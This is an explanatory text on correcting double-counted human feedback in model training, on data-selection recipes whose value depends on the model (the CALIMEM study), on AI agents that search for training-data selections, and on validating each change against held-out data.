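Suppose the software shows an 80% probability, or odds of 4, that a word helps to predict a product's rating. The user thinks this is too high and moves a slider to 70%, or odds of 2.33. If the software treats that answer as independent evidence, it multiplies 4 by 2.33 and gets 9.3, which raises the estimate to about 90% when the user meant to lower it. The correction divides the user's odds by the odds the software showed, so the user's own evidence is 2.33/4, or 0.58. Multiplying 4 by 0.58 gives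 2.33, so the estimate falls to 70% as the user intended.

To test the correction, the researchers trained a model on 500 Amazon reviews of kitchen products. They asked students and researchers to use sliders to rate how relevant each of 70 words and phrases was to a product's star rating. The sliders started at zero for 23 participants and at the model's own estimates for the other 22. The table shows the average squared error of the predicted ratings for 4,649 other reviews, so lower is better.

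| | Sliders started at zero | Sliders started at the model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 1.835 | 1.835 |
| Feedback treated as independent | 1.749 | 1.744 |
| Feedback after correction | Not tested | 1.705 |

Feedback improved the predictions even without the correction, but double counting wasted about 30% of the possible improvement. The correction reduced the error for all 22 participants.

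The displayed estimates also seem to have influenced people's answers. The model gave "heavy" a 20% chance of being relevant. Participants who saw that estimate put the chance at 36% on average, while those who didn't put it at 52%. Schroeder and colleagues found a similar shift towards the labels GPT-4 suggested.

The correction may not have worked for the reason Daee and colleagues give. Ten of the 22 participants said they hadn't paid much attention to the model's estimates, yet the correction improved their results too. If they had ignored the estimates, there would have been no double counting to remove. Applying the same formula to the participants whose sliders started at zero would have shown whether it also helps people who haven't seen the estimates.

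### One recipe, different models

A correction can also suit one model but not another. *CALIMEM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 standard, published methods of selecting biological data on 55 combinations of dataset and model, covering proteins, DNA variants and individual cells. Some methods removed low-quality measurements, others balanced the categories, and others favoured unusual or difficult examples. Each method kept half of the data.

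One task was to combine measurements of cells from different laboratory runs without letting technical differences between the runs hide the biology. On one dataset, the recipe that ranked first for one neural network ranked 11th out of 12 for another. Both networks had the same data with the same errors, so how well the recipe worked depended on the model.

On average, the 12 recipes for selecting data did no better than keeping a random half of it, and they did 0.8% to 8.3% worse than using all of it. Balancing the categories can help a model that neglects rare cell types, but it can be useless or harmful if the classifier already gives rare types extra weight, as some do. Favouring unusual examples can fill the training data with bad measurements unless someone filters those out first. A biologist who knows the data well but doesn't know how the model handles rare types could still choose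 the wrong recipe.

The researchers also had AI agents search for a good selection of training data for each task, much as Kang and colleagues did, with 15 attempts each. In all 24 results that allowed a comparison, training on the basic agent's best selection beat training on the full data. Part of the gain may be luck, as in Kang and colleagues' experiment, because the reported score is the best of the 15 attempts.

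The agents often drew conclusions that were too broad. In one task, an agent balanced the categories after filtering out examples the model was unsure about, and the score fell from 0.860 to 0.853. The agent noted that balancing didn't help and never tried it again, although it had tested balancing only with that filter. The drop was also small enough to be chance variation in a single training run.

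To counter this, the researchers made agents predict each score before seeing it and revise their conclusions when the prediction was wrong. Agents that did this and kept a written memory beat the basic agents in 29 of 30 comparisons on the biological tasks. In a separate test on two of the tasks, adding predictions to the memory raised scores by 0.54 and 1.65 points. The experiment involved no human curators, but a person could easily write down what they expect a correction to do before retraining a model.

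### Checking each change on untouched data

Many of these harms disappear if people check each change on data they didn't use to make it, and undo the change if the model gets worse. *CleanML* gives some support for this. When the researchers chose the cleaning method and classifier by their scores on validation data (part of the training data held back for such choices), cleaning outliers no longer hurt in any of eight comparisons. Cleaning duplicates still hurt in three of eight.

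The check probably failed for duplicates for two reasons. The researchers used validation scores to choose between cleaning methods, but not to decide whether to clean at all. They also calculated those scores on cleaned data, so wrongly deleting difficult records could raise the score. A better check would use the same validation records for every method and include leaving the data uncleaned as an option.

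The check also needs enough data. If a model is about 77% accurate, a test on 100 reviews has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. On 2,500 reviews, the margin is about 1.6 points. Comparing two models on the same reviews is more precise, but Wu and colleagues still couldn't tell whether a fall of about one point on 2,500 reviews was real.

Repeated checks on the same data can also lead to overfitting. This was a risk in the diabetes studies, although some of the health workers' edits lowered even the accuracy they could see. Wu and colleagues suggest a "reusable holdout", which borrows ideas from privacy research to let people check the same data many times with less risk of overfitting.

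This kind of check can't show that a better correction was available. In Daee and colleagues' experiment, the uncorrected feedback would have passed, although correcting it could have reduced the error further.

An overall score can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose accuracy falls by 20 points for a group that makes up 5% of the test data and rises by 1.2 points for everyone else. Overall accuracy rises by 0.14 points, so a developer who looks only at that score would keep the change.
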